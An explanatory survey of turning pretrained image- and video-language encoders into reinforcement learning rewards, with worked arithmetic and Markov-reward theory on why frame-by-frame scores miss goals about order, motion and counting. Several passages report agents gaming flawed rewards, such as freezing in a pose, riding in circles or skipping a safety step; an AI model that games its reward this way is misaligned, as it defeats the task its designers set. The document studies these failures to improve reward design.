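# Video-Language Rewards and Single-Frame Rewards for Goals That Unfold over Time

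## How a pretrained encoder is turned into a reward

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act so that it collects as much reward as possible. The reward is a number, and one way to compute it is to use a neural network that has already learned, from captioned pictures or videos, how well what it is shown matches a description. A camera films the agent, the network compares the footage with a statement of the task, and the closeness of the match becomes the reward. Single-frame rewards score each image separately, while video-language rewards score a stretch of video as a whole, often the entire attempt. The choice hardly matters for a goal such as "the drawer is shut", but it may matter a great deal for walking or for chores that must be done in a set order.

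### A robot arm and a drawer

Pushing a drawer shut is one of the 50 tasks in Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks that McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues (2025) cleaned up and re-released in *Meta-World+*. This task is a convenient example because every basic term corresponds to something obvious in it.

The *state* is the complete description of the simulated world at one moment, including where the arm and the drawer are and how they are moving. An *observation* is the part of the state that reaches the agent or a camera. The Meta-World agent receives 39 numbers: the gripper's position, how far it is open, and the positions and orientations of up to two objects, each for the current and previous steps, plus the coordinates of the goal. An *action* is four numbers, three that move the gripper and one that sets its fingers. After every action, the simulator computes the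 next state and returns a reward. A run of these steps from a starting position to a time limit is an *episode*, and the record of it is a *trajectory*. The agent learns a *policy*, a function from the state to a probability for each possible action.

Training changes the policy so as to raise the expected *return*, which is the sum of the rewards in an episode after discounting:

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

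Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.61 at step 50 and 0.37 at step 100. An agent rewarded for a shut drawer therefore earns more discounted reward by shutting it sooner.

### The trouble with hand-written rewards

The simplest reward for the drawer is 1 when it is shut and 0 otherwise. This *sparse* reward is easy to write but hard to learn from, because an arm that moves at random may never push the drawer far enough to earn anything. In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), a simulated arm had to pick up one brick and stack it on another. When the agent was rewarded only for the finished stack and both bricks started on the table, it did not learn the task.

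A *dense* reward gives the agent feedback at every step, for instance by rewarding it for moving the gripper closer to the drawer. This feedback guides the agent toward the goal, but dense rewards are also where most mistakes in reward design occur. In the brick experiments, one agent flipped the brick over because the designers had computed the grasping reward from the wrong point on it. Another held its brick and never stacked it, because letting go would have ended the grasping reward before the stacking reward began.

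Meta-World's rewards were also hard to design. Its designers first wrote one reward as a fixed sequence of six moves for a pick-and-place task, then trimmed it to fit the other tasks. McLean and colleagues report that on some of those tasks, optimising the reward never produced a policy with a high success rate. The designers then wrote a second set of 50 mostly separate functions, with which a standard learning algorithm reaches roughly 90% success on at least 45 tasks. That is a good result, but it took a second round of expert work, even though the benchmark's tasks are all short and use the same robot arm.

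A reward that survives this process can still favor the wrong behavior. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) finds that two scripted controllers earn at least 75% of a humanoid robot benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, one by hopping while facing backwards and the other by rocking in place. Designers have no method that would rule this out. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that, among the groups asked how they had arrived at their rewards, all eight that described the process had adjusted them by trial and error until the learned driving looked satisfactory. The problem is worse in longer tasks, as in *RDA* (2026), where a human-designed reward gets a simulated humanoid to reach a box but not to finish delivering it.

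The reward function can read the drawer's position directly in a simulator, but in a real room somebody has to install a sensor to measure it, whereas a camera is usually already there.

### Contrastive training

An *encoder* is a trained network that turns an image, a video or a text into a vector of numbers, called its *embedding*. An image encoder and a text encoder can share one embedding space, in which a photograph of a shut drawer is close to the words "a closed drawer". The closeness of the two embeddings can then serve as the reward, so nobody has to write code to detect whether the drawer is closed.

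The best-known pair of this kind is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million images with accompanying text from the internet. A training step takes a batch of $N$ image-text pairs, embeds everything, and computes the similarity of every image to every text. Of these $N \times N$ pairings, $N$ are real and $N^2 - N$ are wrong. The step then adjusts both encoders so that similarity rises for the real pairings and falls for the wrong ones, hence the name *contrastive* training. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, which makes about 1.07 billion wrong pairings in each. For image $i$ the quantity to minimise is

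$$-\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} \exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity between image $i$ and text $j$, and $\tau$, the temperature, is a learned number that sets how much small differences in similarity count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right text out of all $N$. A mirror-image term does the same for each text over all the images, and the loss averages the two.

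This objective only requires the encoders to learn whatever separates the right caption from the others in the batch. If the other captions are about dogs and weddings, recognising a drawer is enough to pick the right one, and the embedding need not encode much about whether the drawer is open or shut.

The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

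$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The top line is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up), and the bottom line is the product of their lengths. The result ranges from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. Real embeddings have hundreds of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose the text "a closed drawer" has the embedding (3, 4, 0), an image of the shut drawer has (4, 3, 0), and an image of the open drawer has (0, 3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. The shut drawer scores (12 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.96 and the open one scores (0 + 12 + 0)/25 = 0.48, so an agent that receives these scores as reward earns more when the drawer is shut. Some methods skip the division and use the dot product alone, so length also affects the reward. If the open drawer's embedding were doubled to (0, 6, 8), its dot product with the text would be 24, the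 same as the shut drawer's.

Video-text training replaces the image with a clip and otherwise changes little. *ViFCLIP* (Farach, Vandeghen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in ViCLIP, a video encoder that starts from CLIP's weights. ViCLIP takes some frames from the video, cuts them into patches, marks each patch with its position in the frame and in time, and processes them together into a single vector for the video. The loss is the one above. *ViFCLIP*, whose own model reads eight frames per video, criticizes the single vector because a detailed caption may describe several actions at different times, and all of them have to share one similarity score.

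An early reward method uses an older type of encoder, which Miech, Laptev and colleagues (2019) trained in *End-to-End Learning of Visual Representations from Uncurated Instructional Videos*. The training data was HowTo100M, more than 100 million clips from narrated instructional YouTube videos. One version of the video network is called S3D. Each training clip is 32 frames long, or 3.2 seconds, and comes with at most 16 spoken words. People talk about a step before or after they show it, and in around half of the pairs the words don't match the picture. Training therefore treats several narrations from around the same time as possible matches for a clip and uses the sum of their scores, so one good match is enough.

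This encoder handles text more crudely than video. It processes each word separately and then keeps the largest value of each feature across all words, so word order has no effect. "Open the drawer, then close the cupboard" and "open the cupboard, then close the drawer" get the same embedding, so a reward that compares a video with that embedding cannot distinguish between the two tasks.

### Stating the goal and scoring the behaviour

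To turn an encoder into a reward, the designer must decide how to state the goal and how much of the behaviour to compare with it at once. The options have not changed much as the field has grown. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 methods for judging robots. The goals are mostly texts, goal images or demonstrations, and the evidence ranges from one observation to a complete attempt.

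A text description of the goal is the easiest to supply, but it is subject to every weakness of the text encoder. A goal image, such as a photograph of the shut drawer, needs no text encoder and is far more exact. However, it also specifies incidental details, such as the lighting and the arm's position, and it cannot show movement. A demonstration video can show the movement, performed by the robot itself or by a person in a kitchen. A video of a person also includes their pace and surroundings, which the encoder would ideally ignore.

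As for scoring, the agent's camera produces images $o_1, \dots, o_T$ over an episode. A *frame score* compares one of them with the goal and takes no account of the frames before or after it:

$$r_t = \mathrm{sim}(g, f(o_t))$$

with $g$ the embedding of the goal and $f$ the image encoder. This is how VLM-RM works, the method that Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, built on CLIP. A *trajectory score* comes from the video as a sequence:

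$$r_T = \mathrm{sim}(g, F(o_1, \dots, o_T)), \qquad r_t = 0 \text{ for } t < T$$

with $F$ a video encoder. Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *RoboCLIP*, score a whole episode this way with an S3D network trained on HowTo100M. The frame score is dense and the trajectory score, in this form, sparse, so the agent gets one number for the entire episode and has to find out which of its actions earned it.

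The *aggregation rule*, which is how a method combines scores or embeddings from different moments, lies between the two. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the rule is the discounted sum. With the numbers from the example above, if the drawer is open for the first 20 frames of a 100-frame episode and shut for the other 80, the frame scores add up to 20 × 0.48 + 80 × 0.96 = 86.4 without discounting. The total is the same if the episode is played backwards, so that the drawer starts shut and opens near the end. Other rules take order into account, such as one that matches the frames of an attempt in sequence with the frames of a demonstration.

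Generative models that take video as input and output text are now also used to score attempts at a task. For example, the reward-design system *RDA* has such a model rate task progress using frames sampled evenly across the attempt.

### Markov rewards and temporally extended goals

A *Markov reward* depends only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) also let it depend on the next state, and prove that some tasks have no Markov reward that captures them. The second set of Meta-World rewards was designed to be Markov. The first set was not, because once the gripper had closed on an object, the reward function stored that fact and used it in later steps.

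Gaon and Brafman (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards*, give the example of a reward for bringing coffee only if somebody asked for it earlier and has not received it yet. This reward is non-Markovian if the state records only the current requests and deliveries, but adding a list of open orders to the state makes it Markovian. Whether a reward is Markovian therefore depends on what the state contains as much as on the task. *DeepDFA* (2026) describes the general case, in which the reward is a function of the entire sequence of states and actions so far.

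A frame score is more restricted than a Markov reward because it is a function of one image, which leaves out much of the state, such as velocities, contact forces and anything hidden behind the arm. A still image of a half-open drawer looks the same whether the drawer is opening or closing, so it does not meet the assumption, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes is common in theoretical work, that the observation reveals the state. A Markov reward with access to the drawer's velocity could score the two cases differently.

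A *temporally extended goal* is one whose fulfilment depends on more than one moment of the episode. Opening a drawer, putting a spoon in and closing it again is such a goal, because a final image of the shut drawer does not show whether the spoon went in. Walking is another, since a robot in any single posture of a stride could be standing still or falling over. The wording of an instruction does not reliably show whether its goal is temporally extended. Sontakke and colleagues use the text "robot closing green drawer", which describes a movement, but if the drawer starts open, the last frame is enough to check that the goal was met, so an encoder can do well on this task without having learned anything about motion.

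When an encoder's reward fails on a goal that unfolds over time, a single frame may lack the needed information, or the rule that aggregates the frames may discard their order. Giving the whole video to a video-language encoder addresses both problems in principle, but the encoder itself may have learned little about time. According to *Clipstral* (2026), CLIP-based video models mostly pool the features of separate frames or learn from video-text data. A plain average of frame features is the same whether the video runs forwards or backwards. Video-text data is scarce and training on it is expensive, which is why *Perception Encoder* (2025) trained on images first and added only a short round of video at the end. A better match between videos and texts doesn't necessarily mean that an encoder has learned more about time either. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through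 Video* (2026) cites a benchmark on which contrastive tuning for physics improved that match but made physical quantities harder to recover from the features. The remaining questions are which goals need the whole video and whether a video-language encoder makes use of it.

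## Scoring one frame at a time against a goal

Many goals, such as getting a robot to kneel, can be judged from a single image, and for these a frame score may be all the reward an agent needs. VLM-RM is an early method of this type and one of the simplest. Rocamonde and colleagues used the released CLIP model without training it further on robot data, and described each task in a single sentence.

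### CLIP as the reward

VLM-RM embeds the task description $l$ and the image $\psi(s)$ that the simulator renders of the state $s$, and pays the agent their cosine similarity:

$$R(s) = \cos\big(h(l),\, f(\psi(s))\big)$$

Here $h$ is CLIP's text encoder and $f$ its image encoder. One weakness of this formula is that much of an image embedding reflects things unrelated to the goal, such as the floor, the lighting and the presence of a robot. VLM-RM therefore has an optional correction that uses a second text, the baseline, which describes the scene without the goal. If the task is "a humanoid robot kneeling", the baseline is "a humanoid robot".

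Let $\mathbf{g}$, $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ be the embeddings of the task, the baseline and the image, all scaled to length 1, and let $L$ be the line through $\mathbf{b}$ and $\mathbf{g}$. The correction moves the image embedding toward its nearest point on that line before comparing it with the task:

$$R_{\alpha}(s) = 1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\alpha\,\text{proj}_L\,\mathbf{s} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{s} - \mathbf{g}\right\|^2$$

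At $\alpha = 0$ the reward is the plain cosine again. At $\alpha = 1$ it depends only on the image's position along the line, so the only differences between images that affect it are those that separate the two texts. This may discard useful information, so $\alpha$ is a setting to tune.

The training loop adds one step to ordinary reinforcement learning. As the agent acts, the program stores each transition (the state, the action and the next state) without a reward. Once a batch has built up, CLIP embeds the rendered images, and the program uses their similarity to the text embedding as the reward. It computes the text embedding only once. The transitions and their rewards then go into a buffer, and a standard algorithm updates the policy from samples of that buffer.

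Rocamonde and colleagues first tried this on two textbook problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a car up a hill. Agents reached 100% success on both for most values of $\alpha$, but they learned to drive the car only after the researchers gave the hill and the car realistic textures. The researchers suspect that the default graphics are too abstract for CLIP. The failure with those graphics has nothing to do with time, since a single frame can show whether the car is at the top of the hill.

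### Eight poses

The main experiment used a simulated humanoid, which trained for 10 million steps per task in episodes of 100 steps. One of the paper's authors watched 100 episodes for each task and counted an episode as a success if the robot held the pose for at least half of it. The robot succeeded in 100% of episodes at kneeling, sitting in the lotus position, standing up, raising its arms and doing the splits. It put its hands on its hips in 64% of episodes, but never succeeded at standing on one leg or crossing its arms. These runs used the cosine without the baseline. The success rates are best cases, because the evaluated policy was the checkpoint with the highest CLIP reward across four training runs.

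The three weaker results probably have two causes. Standing on one leg may be impossible in this simulator, where the robot has round feet. A robot with its hands on its hips or its arms crossed looks much like one that is just standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues conjecture that CLIP can't detect such small differences in posture. Adding the baseline didn't fix any of the three.

Even the successes depended on how the scene was rendered and which encoder was used. With the simulator's original colors and camera, the agent knelt successfully in 36% of episodes. More realistic colors raised that to 91%, and a better camera position raised it to 100%. Encoder size mattered even more. The largest public CLIP model gave 100% success on kneeling and three smaller ones gave 0%, although the reward's agreement with human labels improved smoothly with size. A reward can apparently improve steadily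 across several model sizes before an agent can learn the task from it.

All eight tasks are poses that one photograph can show. The written criteria for judging them include both knees touching the floor and legs stretched out in the side splits. Balance is a partial exception, because a still image may not reveal that a kneeling robot is about to topple. But a robot that topples scores badly in the frames that follow, which lowers its total for the episode. Rocamonde and colleagues chose these goals because they are the easiest to specify with an image encoder, and named video encoders as the way to move beyond them.

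### Goal images and training on video

When the goal is an image instead of a sentence, the reward is how close the current frame is to the goal image in an embedding space. This works well only if the two get closer as the task progresses. Ordinary image encoders don't guarantee this, because they aren't trained on how one scene changes into another.

Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *VIP*, trained an image encoder for this purpose on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person videos of people doing everyday tasks. The method takes a stretch of video and treats its last frame as the goal. It then imagines an agent that pays a penalty of 1 at every step before the goal, so that the value of a frame is minus the discounted number of steps still to go. VIP uses the negative distance between two embeddings as this value:

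$$V(o; g) = -\|\phi(o) - \phi(g)\|$$

where $\phi$ is the encoder, $o$ a frame and $g$ the goal frame. One part of the training loss pulls the first frame of the stretch toward the last. The other part takes neighboring frames from the middle and penalizes distances that don't fit the rule that each frame is one step farther from the goal than the next. Together they make the distance to the goal shrink fairly smoothly over a video. The loss needs no record of the person's actions, so any video of purposeful activity will do.

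In a simulated kitchen with 12 tasks and three camera positions, a planner that searched for actions with a high VIP reward solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% with a larger search budget. When the reward came from other encoders, a larger budget often made results worse, because the stronger search found images that scored well without progress on the task. Agents that learned by trial and error from VIP's reward solved 40% of the tasks, while agents with the same visual features that were rewarded only for success solved none.

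*LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extended this to goals described in words. LIV starts from CLIP's weights and continues training on 90,000 captioned segments of kitchen video. Its loss adds VIP's loss for image goals to CLIP's loss for the last frame and its caption. VIP's loss reduces to CLIP's if it is applied to text goals and every video consists of one repeated frame.

LIV also compares its loss with CLIP's by fine-tuning the same CLIP model on the same robot data with each loss, then giving the resulting reward to a planner. With CLIP's loss, the planner succeeded in 3.2% of attempts in the kitchen and 30.7% on Meta-World tasks. With LIV's loss, it succeeded in 15.2% and 45.3%. CLIP's loss uses only the last frame of each demonstration and leaves the scores of the earlier frames uneven. Since the network and the data were the same, the improvement must come from also training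 on the earlier frames.

When the agent is running, the encoder still gets one image at a time. Training on video can teach it where a frame usually lies on the way to a goal, but not what happened earlier in the current episode.

The training also assumes that people in videos move steadily toward their goals. In one LIV example, a robot lifts a hat higher than it needs to before putting it on a bottle, and the distance to the goal briefly rises. The extra lift is inefficient, so the rise is correct. But as Liang and colleagues point out, this type of distance can also rise during a necessary detour, such as backing away to get a better grip.

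### Three ways to pay out a frame score

VLM-RM rewards the agent with the score of every frame. VIP and LIV use the change in score from one frame to the next as the reward. A third option is to reward the agent only with the score of the last frame. The best policy can differ between these three methods even if the frame scores are identical.

In the drawer example from the previous section, an open drawer scores 0.48 and a shut one scores 0.96. The episode has 100 frames, and for now there is no discounting.

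| What happens to the drawer | Every frame | Last frame only | Sum of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for 20 frames, then shut until the end | 86.4 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Open for 20 frames, shut for 70, open for the last 10 | 81.6 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Open for 99 frames, shut in the last one | 48.5 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Open throughout | 48.0 | 0.48 | 0 |

If every frame is rewarded, the best policy moves to high-scoring frames quickly and stays there. This suits a pose that the robot should hold, but not a task where only the outcome matters. An agent that shuts the drawer early and reopens it at the end earns far more than one that shuts it only at the last moment. Discounting strengthens the preference for speed. With the factor of 0.95 that Rocamonde and colleagues used for the humanoid, a reward 50 steps away counts for only 0.08 times as much as an immediate one, so a rough pose now can earn more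 than a better one later.

Rewarding every frame also makes the overall level of the scores important if the agent can affect how long an episode lasts. The pole-balancing task normally ends when the pole falls, so any positive reward would teach the agent to keep the pole up, regardless of the goal text. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore removed that ending condition. Rewards based on negative distances can instead encourage the agent to end an episode early.

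If only the last frame is scored, the best policy ends the episode in the highest-scoring frame it can reach, and nothing before that frame affects the return. If every episode has the same length, discounting multiplies all returns by the same number, so reaching the goal sooner doesn't increase the return either. A robot that is falling through the goal pose in the last frame scores as well as one that holds the pose. The reward is also sparse, because it comes only once per episode.

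**Change between frames.** Write $c_t$ for the frame score at step $t$. Without discounting, the changes add up to $c_T - c_0$, because everything in between cancels. The agent has no influence on the starting frame, so the best policy is the same as for the last frame alone, but the agent gets feedback at every step. Discounting alters this:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t (c_{t+1} - c_t) = \gamma^{T-1} c_T + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \gamma^{t-1} c_t - c_0$$

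With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 100 steps, the last frame has a weight of 0.37 and the earlier frames share the remaining 0.63. In longer episodes, the last frame's weight shrinks toward zero, leaving a constant times the discounted sum over every frame. Rewarding changes in score is therefore close to rewarding the last frame in short episodes and every frame in long ones.

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the general result behind this. A designer can take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ without changing which policy is best. VIP's reward is the plain distance reward, scaled down, plus a term of this form. Other additions may change which policy is best. For example, an agent learning to ride a bicycle toward a goal learned to ride in circles because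 its designers rewarded progress without an equal penalty for moving away. Including that penalty prevents this, because repeatedly opening and shutting a drawer, for instance, then gives no total reward.

The reward has to reflect the size of each change as well as its direction. One of the rewards tested in *Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal than an earlier one and −1 if it is farther away. In principle, an agent could advance in ten small steps, lose all that progress in one large step, and still end with a total reward of +9. The paper doesn't report an agent doing this.

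None of the three payouts can add information that the individual scores lack, and the next section works out which goals that excludes.

### Where frame scores are still in use

Frame scores have advantages for end states and held poses. They give feedback at every step and need one pass through an image encoder per frame. They also make it easy to change the goal during training, because stored images can be scored again. *GoalLadder* (2025), for example, rewards the agent for being close to the highest-rated candidate among the goal images it has discovered while exploring, and recomputes the rewards for all stored images when another candidate is rated higher.

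Similarity to a goal image is also useful when there is no simulator state. Some researchers now train robot policies inside world models, networks that generate video of what would happen after each action. A normal success check needs the exact positions of objects, which a generated video doesn't contain. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026) therefore compares substitute rewards, including the visual similarity between the predicted image and a goal image.

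Other recent uses have no time dimension. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) trains language models to write code for vector drawings and uses the similarity between the caption and the rendered drawing as the main reward. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Masked Generative Models* (2025) uses a similar reward for image generation, and finds that CLIP improves a model's counting even though CLIP counts badly. The paper's explanation is that training compares images within a group, so CLIP only has to rank them correctly. A robot that collects the score of every frame can't rely on ranking alone, because it adds the scores up and their sizes affect which behavior is best.

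In robotics, newer frame scores often come from generative models. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned one to estimate task progress in steps of 0.1. Its input is the current frame, sometimes with the first frame of the episode. Each training label is the frame's position in a demonstration, so a frame halfway through is labeled 0.5. As with VIP, training uses the order of frames, but each score is computed from very little of the episode.

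On simulated manipulation tasks, this reward raised a policy's success rate from 55.6% to 58.9%, while the simulator's own reward raised it to 60.7%. This is weak evidence, because each condition had only one trained policy and results varied by two or three points between evaluations. The results on real robots are stronger. In those experiments, the researchers used the scores to choose which recorded attempts a policy should imitate, and success at opening a drawer rose from 28 to 37 out of 60 trials. They rated each attempt by the average of its three highest-scoring frames, regardless of the order of those frames.

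Such models are much slower than some CLIP-style encoders. One estimate takes about 0.36 seconds, so Wu and colleagues request one every ten steps and reuse it in between. With a request at every step, a single VLM-RM task of 10 million steps would take about 42 days.

Some designers keep the frame scores and add separate terms for time. *Wan-R1* (2026) trains a video generator to plan a robot's movements by comparing each generated video with a recording of a real robot. One term of the reward uses an image encoder to measure the average similarity between corresponding frames. A second measures whether the two videos progress through the embedding space in the same order, and a third compares how they end.

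## Goals that frame scores cannot express

A safety protocol might require a maintenance robot to turn off the machinery before performing maintenance. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to show how a reward can go wrong when order matters. Suppose the robot's reward is a frame score, and an excellent encoder gives a high score to every frame that shows the robot at the power switch or working on the machine. The robot could still learn to do the maintenance first, because the sum of the scores doesn't depend on their order.

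### Shuffling the frames

Without discounting, the return from a frame score $c$ is

$$G = c(o_1) + c(o_2) + \dots + c(o_T)$$

and a sum does not depend on the order of its terms. If two episodes contain the same frames in a different order, they have the same return, whatever the encoder and whatever the goal. Fifty frames at the switch followed by fifty at the machine earn exactly as much as the reverse. The average, the maximum and the mean of the three best frames are blind to order in the same way. The argument does need the frames to match. If a warning lamp goes out when the power is off, the maintenance frames differ between the two episodes, and so may their scores.

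Discounting makes the return depend on order, but only by favoring high-scoring frames early. That may coincide with the prescribed order by luck. An episode of two frames is enough to show that luck doesn't go far. Let $a$ be the score at the switch and $b$ the score at the machine, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Switch-then-machine has to earn more than machine-then-switch, and also more than standing at the switch for both frames:

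$$a + \gamma b > b + \gamma a \;\Rightarrow\; a > b$$

$$a + \gamma b > a + \gamma a \;\Rightarrow\; b > a$$

No pair of scores satisfies both conditions. If the switch scores higher, the robot gets the most reward by staying there, and if the machine scores higher, the robot gets the most reward by skipping the switch.

Longer episodes don't help, because once the agent reaches the highest-scoring frame it can hold, leaving that frame cannot increase its sum of frame scores, with or without discounting.

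Scoring only the last frame removes the incentive to linger, but the reward then depends only on whether the final image is acceptable. A repaired machine that is switched off looks the same whether it was switched off before or after the repair, so both orders receive the same reward.

### A pose that earns more than running

The same arithmetic applies to goals that have no separate steps, such as running. Suppose a humanoid's stride includes one pose with the left knee forward, which scores 0.30, and one with the right knee forward, which scores 0.28. Holding the first pose for ten timesteps earns 3.0, while alternating between the two earns 5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.28 = 2.9. The robot therefore earns more by freezing in a running pose than by running.

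*MVR* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for humanoid running, where an agent that optimizes image-text similarity keeps returning to the one pose that best matches the word "running" instead of alternating its legs regularly.

A more accurate encoder would not make running earn more than standing still. If both running poses scored 0.30, running and standing still in one of them would tie at 3.0 over ten frames. For running to earn more, each pose would have to score higher when it followed the other, but a frame score by definition does not depend on the previous frame. Rewarding changes in score doesn't help either, because a full stride ends in the pose where it began, so without discounting the changes add up to zero.

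The example assumes that the robot can hold the pose. If the highest-scoring image shows both feet off the ground, gravity prevents the robot from holding it. The behavior that earns the most reward might then be repeated hopping, which involves movement but is still not running.

### Three causes of failure

An agent trained on frame scores may fail because a still image lacks the relevant variable. A photograph of a robot in mid-stride doesn't show how fast it is moving, or whether it is walking forwards or backwards. A person couldn't tell from the photograph either, so a useful test for this cause is to check whether people can judge the goal from a single frame.

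In the maintenance example, by contrast, every frame is clear, but the aggregation rule discards their order. Shuffling the frames of a successful attempt tests for this problem. If a person can identify what happens in each frame but can no longer tell whether the robot followed the instruction, no rule that ignores order can determine it either.

Sometimes, however, the encoder misses a visible difference. Huang and colleagues give the example of "take the red pill" and "take the blue pill", which differ by one word and have very different consequences, but which cosine similarity may barely distinguish. Rocamonde and colleagues could not get a humanoid to cross its arms, which is probably another example, since a person can check that pose from one photograph.

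Frame scores can fail to express a goal because a single frame doesn't show a variable such as speed, because combining the scores loses the order of events, or because the encoder confuses red with blue. Only the first two causes involve time. More frames can supply the speed, and another aggregation rule can preserve the order, but neither will fix the encoder. A failed training run isn't enough to identify the cause, and several causes can combine. If an agent never learns to put down the red cup gently and then the blue one, all three could be responsible.

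### Sorting the goals

Researchers in automated planning faced this problem long before anyone used encoders as rewards. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a care robot whose duties include making sure that a patient takes a pill exactly once every eight hours and visiting the rooms of a ward in a given order. In both cases, the reward depends on a sequence of states rather than any single state. The table below lists eight kinds of goal, including the pill task, each with an example chosen to be hard for a frame score.

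| Kind of goal | Hard example | Difficulty for a frame score |
|---|---|---|
| End state | The stove is off, but the robot's arm hides the knob | None in principle, given a clear view |
| Held state | Keep a tray level for 50 steps without a break | Two stretches of 25 steps earn as much as one of 50 |
| Motion | Walk backwards | A still image shows the posture but not the direction |
| Repeated cycle | Run with alternating legs | Holding the best-scoring pose earns at least as much |
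| Ordered subtasks | Turn off the machine, then repair it | Both orders can consist of the same frames |
| Count of events | Give a pill exactly once in eight hours | A second pill looks like the first and earns the same again |
| Constraint on the way | Fetch coffee without crossing a wet floor | One bad frame costs little next to many good ones |
| Manner of execution | Put a glass down gently | The glass looks the same after a hard landing |

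Frame scores suit goals defined by an end state or a held state such as kneeling. A held state poses a difficulty only when it must continue without interruption.

A sum of frame scores can enforce any constraint that is visible in one frame, provided that the penalty for breaking it exceeds whatever the agent could gain. Similarity scores usually don't provide penalties that large. Suppose ordinary frames score 0.28, frames at the goal 0.30, and a frame on the wet floor 0.20. A shortcut with one wet frame loses 0.08 compared with an ordinary frame. If it gets the robot to the goal five steps sooner, it gains 5 × 0.02 = 0.10, so it raises the total score by 0.02. No penalty on single frames can express a constraint that refers to the past, such as not touching food after touching the bin.

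Goals about motion and manner require less information than goals about order and counting. Walking backwards and putting a glass down gently both depend on velocities, so a Markov reward computed from the simulator's velocities can handle both. With ordered subtasks and counts, two episodes can reach the same physical state, including velocities, after different histories, so even the full state is not enough unless it contains a record of the past. Running is in between. Forward speed is in the state, but a robot hopping on one leg also has forward speed, and checking that the feet alternate requires knowing which foot landed last.

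### What Markov rewards can and cannot express

The theory of reward functions makes this last distinction precise. Abel and colleagues define a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. For each definition, they prove that in some environments there are tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one of their examples, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The state is the agent's position. No reward based on positions and moves makes the four acceptable policies (always left, right, up, or down) better than all the others.

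A smaller example from the same paper shows why. The agent passes through two states and has the same two actions, $x$ and $y$, in each. Its task is to use each action exactly once. Write $R_1$ and $R_2$ for the rewards in the two states. The acceptable trajectories earn

$$R_1(x) + \gamma R_2(y) \quad\text{and}\quad R_1(y) + \gamma R_2(x)$$

and the unacceptable ones earn

$$R_1(x) + \gamma R_2(x) \quad\text{and}\quad R_1(y) + \gamma R_2(y)$$

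The two acceptable trajectories together contain the same four terms as the two unacceptable ones, so the two pairs have the same total return. Therefore, no choice of rewards and discount factor can give both acceptable trajectories a higher return than both unacceptable ones.

Behind this is a general fact about the value of a policy $\pi$, its expected discounted return:

$$V^{\pi} = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,\rho^{\pi}(s,a)$$

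where $\rho^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. A Markov reward can put a price on each action in each state, but not on a combination of two of them.

Because the value is a weighted sum of rewards, Abel and colleagues can use linear programming to find a reward for a given task, or to show that none exists, in polynomial time. The method requires a complete list of the environment's states and transitions, which nobody has for a robot in a kitchen.

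They also estimated how often a task cannot be expressed with a Markov reward. For small environments, most with four states and three actions, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies per setting, each set defining a task. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed, and the share of these tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. So inexpressible tasks are not limited to contrived examples. But people don't choose their goals at random, so the experiment gives little idea of how common such tasks are among goals people actually have.

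Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, work out exactly where the boundary lies. They start from preferences between histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of rational choice, there is a utility function $u$ that represents them. A designer could then reward each step with the utility it adds to the history so far. That reward always reproduces the preferences, but computing it can require a complete record of the past. A reward that depends only on the latest step exists if and only if the utility has the form

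$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $t$ is the first step, $h$ is the rest of the history, and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that may differ from step to step.

Because $\gamma(t)$ is never negative, changing the first step can't reverse the preference between two continuations. The maintenance protocol violates this if the robot's observations don't show whether the power is on. If the robot has already used the switch, starting the repair is better than using the switch again, but if it has only waited, using the switch is better.

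Bowling and colleagues find that the task of using each action once fails for the same reason, and that adding information to the state fixes the problem. They are less persuaded by another of Abel's examples, in which the acceptable policy differs from an unacceptable one only in a state that the agent never reaches. Because both policies produce identical behavior, Bowling and colleagues argue that no goal could distinguish them.

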